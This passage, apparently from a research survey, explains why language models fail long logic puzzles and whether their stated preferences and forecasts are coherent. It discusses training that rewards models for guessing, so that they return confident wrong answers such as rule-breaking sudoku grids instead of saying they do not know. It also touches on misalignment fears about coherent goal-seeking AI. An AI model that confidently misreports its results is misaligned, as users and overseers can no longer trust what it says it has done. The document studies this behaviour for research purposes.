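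In many of the October failures, the model didn't finish the puzzle. On Sudoku-Extreme, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the output limit in 14 of its 23 failures, and technical errors caused 6 of Astra's failures and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's. On the puzzles they answered, Opus 5.5 was right 75% of the time and Astra 77%. Other failures were wrong answers. GPT-6.1 Sol returned 12 grids that broke the rules of sudoku, which anyone could see by checking the rows, columns and boxes.

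The models made both clerical and logical errors on the mazes. Each model got 16 to 18 of its 50 answers wrong because it drew the grid incorrectly, almost always by writing a row of 29 characters instead of 30. In another 14 to 21, it found a path through the maze but not the shortest one.

These puzzles are not hard for a computer. Davis and colleagues' paper is mainly about a small neural network that they trained on 1,000 sudokus in 13 minutes. It rules out digits, guesses when it gets stuck, and starts again if it detects a contradiction. It solved 99.988% of 422,786 hard sudokus. It gave four wrong answers in about 1.27 million attempts, and in its other failures it gave no answer.

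The network's skill is narrow, however. When Davis and colleagues tried a simple adaptation of it on ARC-AGI, a family of tests in which the solver must work out the rules from a few examples, it got only about 36% right. Language models are much more flexible, but they are far less reliable on hard sudokus than this network, which took minutes to train.

### Long chains of deduction

A sudoku may force the solver to guess and backtrack. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, October 2026) removed this difficulty and varied only the length of the argument. In one example, an employee may use a computer system if she has approval for it and has completed her security training. She has approval if the system is authorised and someone has verified her, and so on down to plain facts, such as that Alice has completed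 her training. The model has to decide whether Alice may use the system.

The test problems have the same form but use meaningless symbols. Only one rule leads to each conclusion, so the model never has to choose between ways to derive it. The depth of a problem is the number of rules in its longest chain.

All eight models, released between February and April 2026, did almost perfectly on the shallowest problems. Most scored close to chance at depths greater than 10. GPT-5.5 did best, but it was right only 67% of the time at a depth of 20. Since half of the conclusions follow from the rules, a model could get 67% by solving a third of the problems and guessing on the rest. An ordinary interpreter for Prolog, the programming language used in the test, solves even the largest problems in about half a second.

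Models also gave wrong reasons for some right answers. At a depth of 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 conclusions that did not follow, but it identified the missing fact in only 34 of these cases. A language model marked these explanations, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Several models answered "no" more often as the problems got deeper, whether or not the conclusion followed.

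Deeper problems are also longer. At a depth of 22, the model has to read about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts, and few people could do that without a mistake. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues held the length constant in a smaller experiment, accuracy still fell with depth, from 86% to 68%. They limited the models' output to between 64,000 and 82,000 tokens and did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so these results may already be out of date for the best systems.

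### Harder puzzles in ordinary language

*HyperLogic* tests somewhat newer models on long written problems in Chinese. Students with some training in logic wrote short puzzles, and AI agents then made them longer and more complicated. Two other agents translated each finished puzzle into formal logic so that a program could compute the answers, and a human expert settled any disagreements.

Seven leading models got between 84% and 90% of the students' original puzzles right. On the harder versions, scores ranged from 45% to 78%, with GPT-5.6 Sol at the top. These puzzles average nearly five questions each, and a single mistake fails the whole puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93% of the individual questions correctly. For most of the models, the most common mistake was overlooking cases that the rules allow.

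The researchers also wrote 100 puzzles with far more possibilities than a model could list in its answer. Claude Opus 5 had the best score when answering directly, at 15.6%. It solved 55.7% when it could write and run its own programs, and every other model gained at least 17 points. Access to a ready-made library of logic tools raised Opus 5's score only slightly, to 57.0%, and lowered the scores of two other models. A program can search millions of cases without error, but it will search the wrong cases if the model has misread a rule.

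Zhang and colleagues designed these 100 puzzles to be too hard for direct answers, so low direct scores were expected. The scores with programs are more informative. But the agents that translated the puzzles ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the same two models that scored highest with the logic library. If both agents misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way and the expert missed it, the error would raise those models' scores.

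Wrong answer keys are common in this field. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of FOLIO, an older logic test, which found mistakes in 42.5% of the test's translations into formal logic. Correcting the answers changed models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. Three current models all score about 85% on FOLIO, but we should not assume that the missing 15% are errors of logic.

### Mathematics and ARC-AGI

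Language models did far better in mathematics during the same months. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult problems that the research institute Epoch AI maintains. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

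The current set has only 43 problems, so each one is worth more than two percentage points. It also differs from the set used to test models in 2025. Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that it had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The number of manuscripts leaves out the problems on which the model failed, so it is not a success rate. Outsiders cannot use the model, so they cannot test it on hard sudokus.

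The newest ARC test, ARC-AGI-3, places an AI in small game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's method of managing the model's working context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models from different companies, and it does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

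The set-up around a model can matter a lot, since the same model scored 37 points higher on ARC in one set-up than in another on the same day. This makes it hard to compare Astra's results across subjects. It scored almost 98% on research mathematics but only 68% on hard sudokus and 26% on mazes. In the puzzle tests it had to give its whole answer at once and within an hour, and a single misplaced character could make a maze solution wrong. It would probably have done much better on both kinds of puzzle if it could have written a program to solve them.

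### Which version of the premise is still true?

The puzzle argument assumed that language models fail logic puzzles that people find easy. This is no longer true of ordinary zebra puzzles, and it is doubtful for short written puzzles like the ones the students composed. The clearest evidence for the assumption, from Malek, Ge and colleagues, is about models from 2025. The newest models may still fail some easy puzzles, but the tests from autumn 2026 cannot show this, because their hardest puzzles would take most people a long time and none of the researchers measured how people do on them.

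The evidence supports a narrower premise, that the best models still often fail puzzles that need a long series of correct steps or a complete list of possibilities when they have to answer directly, even if the rules are simple. They do better when they can check their moves or run programs, but they still fail the hardest written puzzles more than 40% of the time.

We can learn much less from this version about how the models compare with people. An ordinary computer program can easily solve the sudokus, mazes and chains of deduction, so the models' mistakes on them show that language models are less reliable than much simpler software. Someone who can run that software can find and correct these mistakes, but a person working with only a pencil may do no better than the models.

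## Why do models that prove theorems still fail at puzzles?

One reason is that long puzzles and hard theorems are difficult in different ways. A theorem may require an idea that few mathematicians would have, but its proof may take only fifty steps. A maze of 30 by 30 cells requires no such idea, but a model that draws its answer has to write 900 characters without misplacing one. If the model gets each step or character right 99.9% of the time, it will complete the proof 95% of the time and the maze 41% of the time.

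Developers can also run a model many times and keep only the proofs that a checker such as Lean accepts, whereas most puzzle tests score every attempt. But this filtering cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's score of almost 98% on FrontierMath, because that score includes failed attempts. Researchers have proposed several causes for the puzzle failures, and some look much easier to remove than others.

### Small errors add up

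If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. A Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. A model with p = 0.999 finishes without a mistake about 36% of the time, and one with p = 0.9999 does so about 90% of the time, though the two would score almost the same on a test of single moves.

By the same formula, a model completes a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps half the time. This is about 69 steps if p = 0.99, 690 if p = 0.999, and 6,900 if p = 0.9999, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

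*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they have nothing to plan. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

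The models also made mistakes more often as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. They suggest this is because training teaches a model to produce likely continuations, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record contained no errors, so length by itself lowers accuracy too.

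A rising error rate might help to explain Apple's results. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so if the error rate per move were constant, the success rate at eight would be roughly the square of the rate at seven. A model that solved seven discs 70% of the time would solve eight about 49% of the time. Claude almost never succeeded at eight discs, which looks like a steeper drop than a constant error rate would produce.

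On the other hand, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a simple accumulation of small random errors fitted the results of a similar test. Models had to write the first moves for a tower of ten discs. The researchers labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. The prompt included a rule that gave every move, so the models that failed did so because they didn't follow a rule they had been given.

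This is good evidence that slips alone can ruin a long solution, but it doesn't show they caused every failure in Apple's test. Even with p = 0.99, Claude should have solved the 11-move river crossing 90% of the time, but it failed that too.

### Checking, voting and starting again

The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the answer. Suppose instead that a model makes one error per 1,000 moves but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors. That leaves one error per 10,000 moves, which raises its chance of completing the ten-disc tower from 36% to 90%.

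Models are often poor at noticing mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses in which most of the apparent checking in a model's written reasoning had little effect on its final answer. They trained three small models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge whether their own solutions were right. They then asked the models to judge another model's solutions. The smallest was right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after learning to solve problems, and 62.3% after learning to judge solutions. Learning to judge also improved its problem-solving slightly more than learning to solve did.

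The pattern was weaker in the largest of the three models, whose judgement improved almost as much from training on solving as from training on judging. All three are far smaller than the leading models, which may check their own work much better. Still, the results suggest that models check their work poorly partly because of what developers reward, so developers could reduce the problem.

Another remedy is to give the model one step at a time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle requiring more than a million moves. Each call to the language model produced one move. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer led by a fixed number of votes, and it discarded responses that showed signs of being unreliable.

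Voting helps so much because requiring a slightly larger lead makes errors far rarer. A twenty-disc puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Suppose each vote is right 99.9% of the time, the votes are independent, and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. If an answer needs a two-vote lead to win, about one decision in a million will be wrong, and the system will finish without a mistake only 35% of the time. With a three-vote lead, about one decision in a billion will be wrong, and the system will finish without a mistake 99.9% of the time. Under these assumptions, adding one vote to the required lead makes up for a task a thousand times longer.

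Voting corrects only random errors. If a model prefers the wrong move in some position, asking it more often makes the mistake almost certain.

Splitting up the task also requires someone to know how to split it. In one method that *LEAD* (2026) tests, the model is given only the current position and must return one move and the resulting position, so it never sees its earlier mistakes. This suits the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives the next move, but is less suited to a hard sudoku, where a solver who has guessed a digit must remember the guess to undo it.

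### How much can a model compute before it writes a word?

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token. Each layer can do a huge number of calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can do in a row before it writes a token.

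According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems that transformers can solve when they answer immediately in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if its components can take a majority vote of their inputs. Working out what follows from a large set of "if p and q, then r" rules is probably outside this class. Each conclusion may depend on another, as in the employee's chain of approvals, and nobody knows how to follow arbitrarily long chains in a fixed number of layers. Most experts think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

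A model can get round this limit by writing down intermediate results and building on them, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a model that writes T intermediate steps can do up to T calculations in sequence, however few layers it has.

According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer that writes out steps can do little more than one that answers immediately if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, which might mean 20 steps for a problem of a million tokens. If the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the problem's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a result that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*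 (2026) credits to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. With no limit on the steps, a transformer could simulate any computer program by writing down the contents of the computer's memory as it went.

These theorems prove that a suitable transformer exists, but training may not produce it. The limit on immediate answers also depends on the transformer's design. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses "looped" transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so they can do long calculations without writing them down.

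Sinha and colleagues tested how much written reasoning helps by asking models to add up the values of many words in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably do even four additions. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, did more than 100. GPT-5 did more than 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet was next with 432. These figures are from September 2025.

Counting letters is a simpler example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, checked each letter, and correctly answered 1.

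Models also seem to look ahead largely by writing out their reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal state at each point in its reasoning could predict the next eight tokens. The state contained little information about them, and longer-range plans appeared only in tasks with a regular pattern. If this is generally true, a model that starts a zebra puzzle with a bad guess may have no sign of the contradiction until its written reasoning reaches it. But the internal state might hold plans in a form that the test could not detect.

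The limit on a single pass explains why models do badly when they have to answer immediately. It explains much less about the failures of reasoning models, which can write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. These models more often fail because they run out of the tokens they are allowed to write, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in most of its failures on hard sudokus.

### Familiar wording

On an imaginary island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A says, "B is a knave", and B says, "We are the same kind." If A were a knave, his statement would be false, so B would be a knight. But then B's statement would also be false, which is impossible for a knight. So A is a knight, which makes B a knave.

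If B instead says "We are different kinds," A cannot be the knight, because B would then be a knave who had told the truth. So B is the knight and A is the knave. The two puzzles look almost identical but have opposite answers.

A model trained on many examples of the first version may give the same answer to the second. Testers can detect this habit by giving credit only when the model solves both versions. A model that always named A as the knight would get half of the individual puzzles right but none of the pairs.

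Kalai and colleagues describe the general problem as a difference between the questions in a model's training data and the ones it is asked later. For example, they say some models may get wrong whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question is rare in their training text. The altered surgeon riddle fits the same explanation.

Older studies found that small changes to a problem could greatly lower a model's accuracy. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, cite research suggesting that transformers often solve problems by matching them to examples from training instead of applying general rules. In their own tests, GPT-4o solved 94.6% of a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. It solved 90.3% of a version that gives the answer and asks for one of the starting numbers, and 69.1% of a version that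 replaces one number with a much larger one.

Some of that last drop came from poor arithmetic. When GPT-4o wrote Python programs to do the sums, its accuracy fell by 12 points instead of 25.5, from 87.7% to 75.7%. He and Wang also cite evidence that memorisation was not the full explanation, because GPT-4 did better on a newly written set of similar problems than on the original.

Recent models do well on many problems they cannot have memorised, such as the short puzzles that students wrote for *HyperLogic*. But an altered version of a famous riddle is a better test of whether models fail by repeating a memorised answer, because a new puzzle has no old answer to repeat. Wording still affects some recent models' answers. GPT-5.4, for example, answers stacked negations inconsistently.

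This particular weakness should be easy to remove, because developers could write programs that generate any number of paired knights-and-knaves puzzles and train models on both versions. The general habit may be harder to remove, because a model that has learned to read one famous riddle carefully may still misread another, just as KataGo often stayed vulnerable to new versions of the ring strategy.

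### Rewards for guessing

None of these causes explains why a model that cannot solve a puzzle gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, developers train and select models using tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right therefore averages a quarter of a point by guessing and gets nothing by saying it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

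One proposal is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so the model should decline.

Guessing also starts earlier, when developers train a model to imitate a huge body of text before training it to answer questions. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage would produce errors even if the text contained none. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, because no pattern links a person to a date. They stress that a finished system need not make such errors. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those tools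 cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly separates a minimum error rate, which comes from basic limits and flawed data, from the errors that incentives add. It points out that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings can make a model sound more confident than it should.

Models now give some warning of their mistakes, but not much. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), about 75% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Of the answers that expressed doubt, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the rest. When a question left out information needed to answer it, models that answered anyway mentioned the gap or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 cases.

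On the hard sudokus, GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes returned grids that broke the rules, whereas the small network that Davis and colleagues trained nearly always gave no answer when it failed. Better incentives could lead a language model to report that it found no solution in many of the cases where it now gives a wrong answer, though they would not make it better at sudoku.

### Handing the logic to a solver

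A language model can avoid long deductions by translating the puzzle into a form an exact solver can handle. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, built such a system for zebra puzzles. The model turns each clue into a command, and the solver looks for an arrangement that satisfies all of them. A proper zebra puzzle has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none or several, the system returns an error and prompts the model to revise its commands.

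With this system, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters solved 95.0% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, compared with 70.9% without it. On the largest puzzles, its accuracy rose from 6.5% to 88.5%. Some of the difference may be due to the researchers' limit of 4,096 tokens for each direct answer.

The best model in the study, Devstral Small 2, solved 979 of the 1,000 puzzles with the solver's help. Skaisgiris and colleagues sorted its 21 failures by cause:

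| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The model invented, omitted or misused commands | 10 |
| The model produced no reasoning or commands | 6 |
| A clue was ambiguous | 2 |
| The software lost part of a correct solution when converting it into the final table | 3 |

The first 18 failures occurred in the language model's part of the work, but few of them came from difficult clues. In one case, the model translated every clue but left out the command that sets up the puzzle, a kind of slip that software could detect and correct automatically. None of the 21 failures came from a faulty deduction by the solver.

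One of the ambiguous puzzles gave every person both a "pet" and an "animal", and "cat" was an option in both categories. When a clue mentioned "the person who has a cat", the model took the cat to be the animal, but the intended reading was the pet. The wrong reading led to a contradiction, so a system that then tried the other reading could have found the answer.

However, feedback from a solver would not catch every misreading. Each version of the knights-and-knaves puzzle has exactly one solution, so if a model wrote "same" where the puzzle said "different", the solver would return the wrong person as the knight without reporting an error.

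Translation is even harder when a problem relies on unstated knowledge. He and Wang found that GPT-4o solved 28.2% of ZebraLogic by written reasoning and 71.7% when it wrote Python for a solver, after seeing one worked example. But on a test of everyday scientific arguments, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 27.4% when it had to translate them into Prolog. A person fills in the missing assumptions, whereas a solver uses only those that the model writes down. Newer models may translate much better than GPT-4o, but they would still have to decide which unstated assumptions to include.

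### The limits that would remain

Better training, more room to write and solvers could probably remove most of the errors described so far. Other failures would remain because some problems take too long for any agent with limited computing power to solve. Kalai and colleagues note that even a superhuman AI cannot break the laws of computational complexity. If someone asks it to decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, its best answer may be "I don't know".

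Achille and Soatto (2025) argue in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that when a program can check answers, the real limit is time. An agent could prove a theorem without knowing any mathematics by trying every possible proof until the checker accepted one. If finding a proof meant making 100 choices between two options, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

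Learning shortens the search. Achille and Soatto prove that each bit of information the training data share with the solution can at best halve the search time. If the data supplied 70 of the 100 bits in this example, about a billion combinations would remain, and the machine could try them all in roughly a second. This helps explain why a model can prove a difficult theorem that resembles its training data in useful ways, yet fail at a simpler problem that does not.

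A shortage of time can excuse an agent for failing to find a solution, but it seldom excuses a wrong answer that would be easy to check. Filling in a hard sudoku may take a long search, but checking a finished grid takes hardly any time. An advanced system that has enough time to search for a solution certainly has enough time to check it.

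## Are language models consistent in what they prefer and predict?

Researchers can test whether a language model's preferences and forecasts are coherent by asking it many related questions and looking for answers that conflict. Unlike grading a puzzle, this doesn't require knowing the right answer. The test is therefore useful for preferences, which can't be graded that way, and for forecasts, which can be graded only after the event.

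### From forced choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to choose between possible events. The 500 events included the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. Each question described two events, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed it to reply only with "A" or "B".

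A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard statistical tool for choices that vary. It assumes that an outcome's utility shifts from one occasion to the next around a fixed average, following a bell curve, and that the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking x over y is then

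Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should pick x in Φ(1), or about 84%, of trials.

Pairing 500 outcomes gives 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked language models about only some of them. They then looked for the averages and variances that best fitted each model's answers. If those values also predict the model's answers about other pairs, a single ranking explains its choices well.

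These predictions were more accurate for larger models, whose choices also formed fewer cycles. For random groups of three outcomes, the researchers estimated how often a model's preferences would form a cycle, such as preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The largest models did this less than 1% of the time. A model that chose at random would do it 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

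This is good evidence that large models rank very different outcomes transitively. But a random group of three seldom contains outcomes of nearly equal value, which are the most likely to produce cycles. Suppose a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 70% of the time. If all three variances are equal, the formula implies that it picks x over z about 85% of the time. These percentages fit a utility function exactly, yet if we ask about each pair only once, the answers will form a cycle about 15% of the time.

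Models also sometimes always choose "A", or always choose "B", regardless of which outcome is listed first. Averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick. The fitted utilities predict choices better after this averaging, which supports their view. But a 50–50 split could also come from a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Forced choices alone cannot distinguish indifference from a gap, so they cannot show that a model's preferences are complete. To tell the two apart, we would have to improve one option slightly and ask again.

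Expected utility theory also requires a gamble's utility to equal the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers tested this more directly by asking models to compare ordinary outcomes with gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, this gamble should have a utility of 0.5. The typical gap between a gamble's fitted utility and this weighted average was smaller for larger models. The same was true of uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, where the average is taken over the possible winners. Choices like those in the Allais paradox would widen the gap, so larger models seem to come closer to obeying the independence axiom, though none obeyed it exactly.

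Their results on money and time give less support to coherence. When models chose between $1,000 now and various sums later, the larger models' choices fitted hyperbolic discounting better than the smaller models' did. In this pattern, common in people, money loses value quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose an agent values $1 in n months at 1/(1 + 0.2n) dollars today. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, which is worth only $917 to it. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months (worth $306) to $1,000 in 12 months (worth $294). If it applies the same rule a year later, it will switch to the $1,000, and a trader could charge it a small fee for each switch. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about delays from the present, so they did not test whether any model would reverse its choice.

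### Improving an option step by step

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. The researchers took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. For example, the versions of a statement about a generator might range from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each version was clearly better than the one below it, and 100 of these seven-step "ladders" passed.

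The researchers then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model picks a mediocre generator over one of these rivals 60% of the time, it should pick a good generator over that rival at least 60% of the time. So the share of trials in which a step is chosen over any one rival should never fall as we go up a ladder. With 100 ladders and 30 rivals, each model faced this test 3,000 times.

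The table gives the percentage passed by the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average pass rate across all 16 set-ups was 59.5%. If falls were independent, the win rate would have fallen at about 8% of the steps. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so the models are much closer to coherence than to chance. They also understood the ladders, since they picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average when comparing them directly.

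A model can fail the test without having circular preferences. If it picks the mediocre generator over the rival every time but the good generator over the rival only 60% of the time, it still prefers both to the rival. Its preferences form a cycle only if it picks the good generator over the rival less than half the time. It would then prefer the good generator to the mediocre one, the mediocre one to the rival, and the rival to the good one.

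A pass can also be weak evidence of coherence. If the rival is an outcome such as saving many lives, a coherent model may reject even the best generator, so its win rate will be zero at every step. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rate hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top. A version of GLM-4.5 with no training as an assistant had the lowest score, 10.1%. The researchers measured its exact probabilities instead of counting replies, so even tiny drops could count as failures.

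Written reasoning improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, especially the smallest, but lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Larger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) may make preferences more coherent, but they did not test this.

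They conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. The two sets of results may still be compatible. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of very different abilities, some with only half a billion parameters, and mostly asked about outcomes that differ in many ways. The ladders test whether a model responds correctly to small differences. A model may learn to rank outcomes roughly long before it gets these small differences right.

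With reasoning, models passed 89% of tests on ladders about life and species but only 39% on ladders about personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models learn contradictory values from text about disputed subjects. This is plausible, but the 89% figure comes from only four ladders and the 39% figure from three.

### Do stated preferences affect behaviour?

A coherent agent should also act to get what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models. They asked about political policies and about saving lives across different countries, religions and animal species. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

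They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing the prize.

Excluding ties, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Work done after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons against work done under the ordinary instructions, so the models were able to do better. The work got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so what the sponsor would fund did have some effect.

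This result could arise because a model treats the sponsor as fictional, or because its developers trained it to work equally hard for any acceptable cause. Still, Zhou and Ackerman's finding is a serious problem for anyone who treats the fitted utilities as goals, because an agent can give coherent answers to questions about kayaks and poverty without those answers affecting what it does.

Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. When they asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a favourite painting is much closer to a forced choice than writing a better essay is.

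A model's preferences may also depend on its deployment context. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they added typing errors to the questions, translated them, or put long software records before them. However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that deployment context changes which countries a model prefers. Even if a model's preferences were coherent within each context, someone could exploit it by moving it between contexts. If it preferred A to B in one context and B to A in another, it might pay to swap them after each move.

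Redescribing the outcomes is a harder test of consistency than rewording the question. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the preferences models state with the choices they make in particular situations, includes such a test. A model chooses between a treatment that saves 100 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of success, and a variant changes the wording about people being "saved". If 300 people are ill, saving 100 is the same as letting 200 die. Many people choose differently depending on which description they read, and no utility function over what happens to the patients can explain why.

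### Forecasts and valuations

Consistency tests are especially useful for forecasts because they can reveal an error years before the event. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, who ran the checks on chess programs, also tested GPT-4's forecasts in 2023. It sometimes predicted a worse sports record for a later year than for an earlier one. A record for the 100 metres can only get faster, so if a model forecasts 9.5 seconds for 2030 and 9.55 for 2035, at least one forecast must be wrong.

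A model with inconsistent probabilities would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, so tests of forecasts come closer than puzzle scores to measuring the coherence that the theorems are about. But GPT-4 is far behind current systems, so its mistakes are weak evidence about theirs.

Some developers now use language models to estimate how much a person would value different options. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the average of such estimates, and found that the estimates were not consistent. If a model estimates that a customer would pay $50 more for one flat than for a second, and $30 more for the second than for a third, it should estimate a difference of $80 between the first and the third. An estimate of $60 would contradict the other two, but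 it wouldn't show that the model's own preferences are incoherent.

### The hot mess thesis

All of these studies look for signs that models are becoming more coherent, but in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suspected that more intelligent agents are usually less coherent. He wrote that many fears about advanced AI assume a superintelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", pursuing one goal more consistently than any person or institution does.

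He tested this with 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. In each category, the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and pointed out that the raters disagreed widely about coherence. The raters may also have mistaken goals they didn't understand for a lack of goals. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but have plans that are harder for us to follow.

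The question about coherence also combined how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function with how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A reader later suggested that raters would take the first part to mean having simple goals. A person's goals are more complicated than a thermostat's, but they can be just as coherent in the sense of the theorems.

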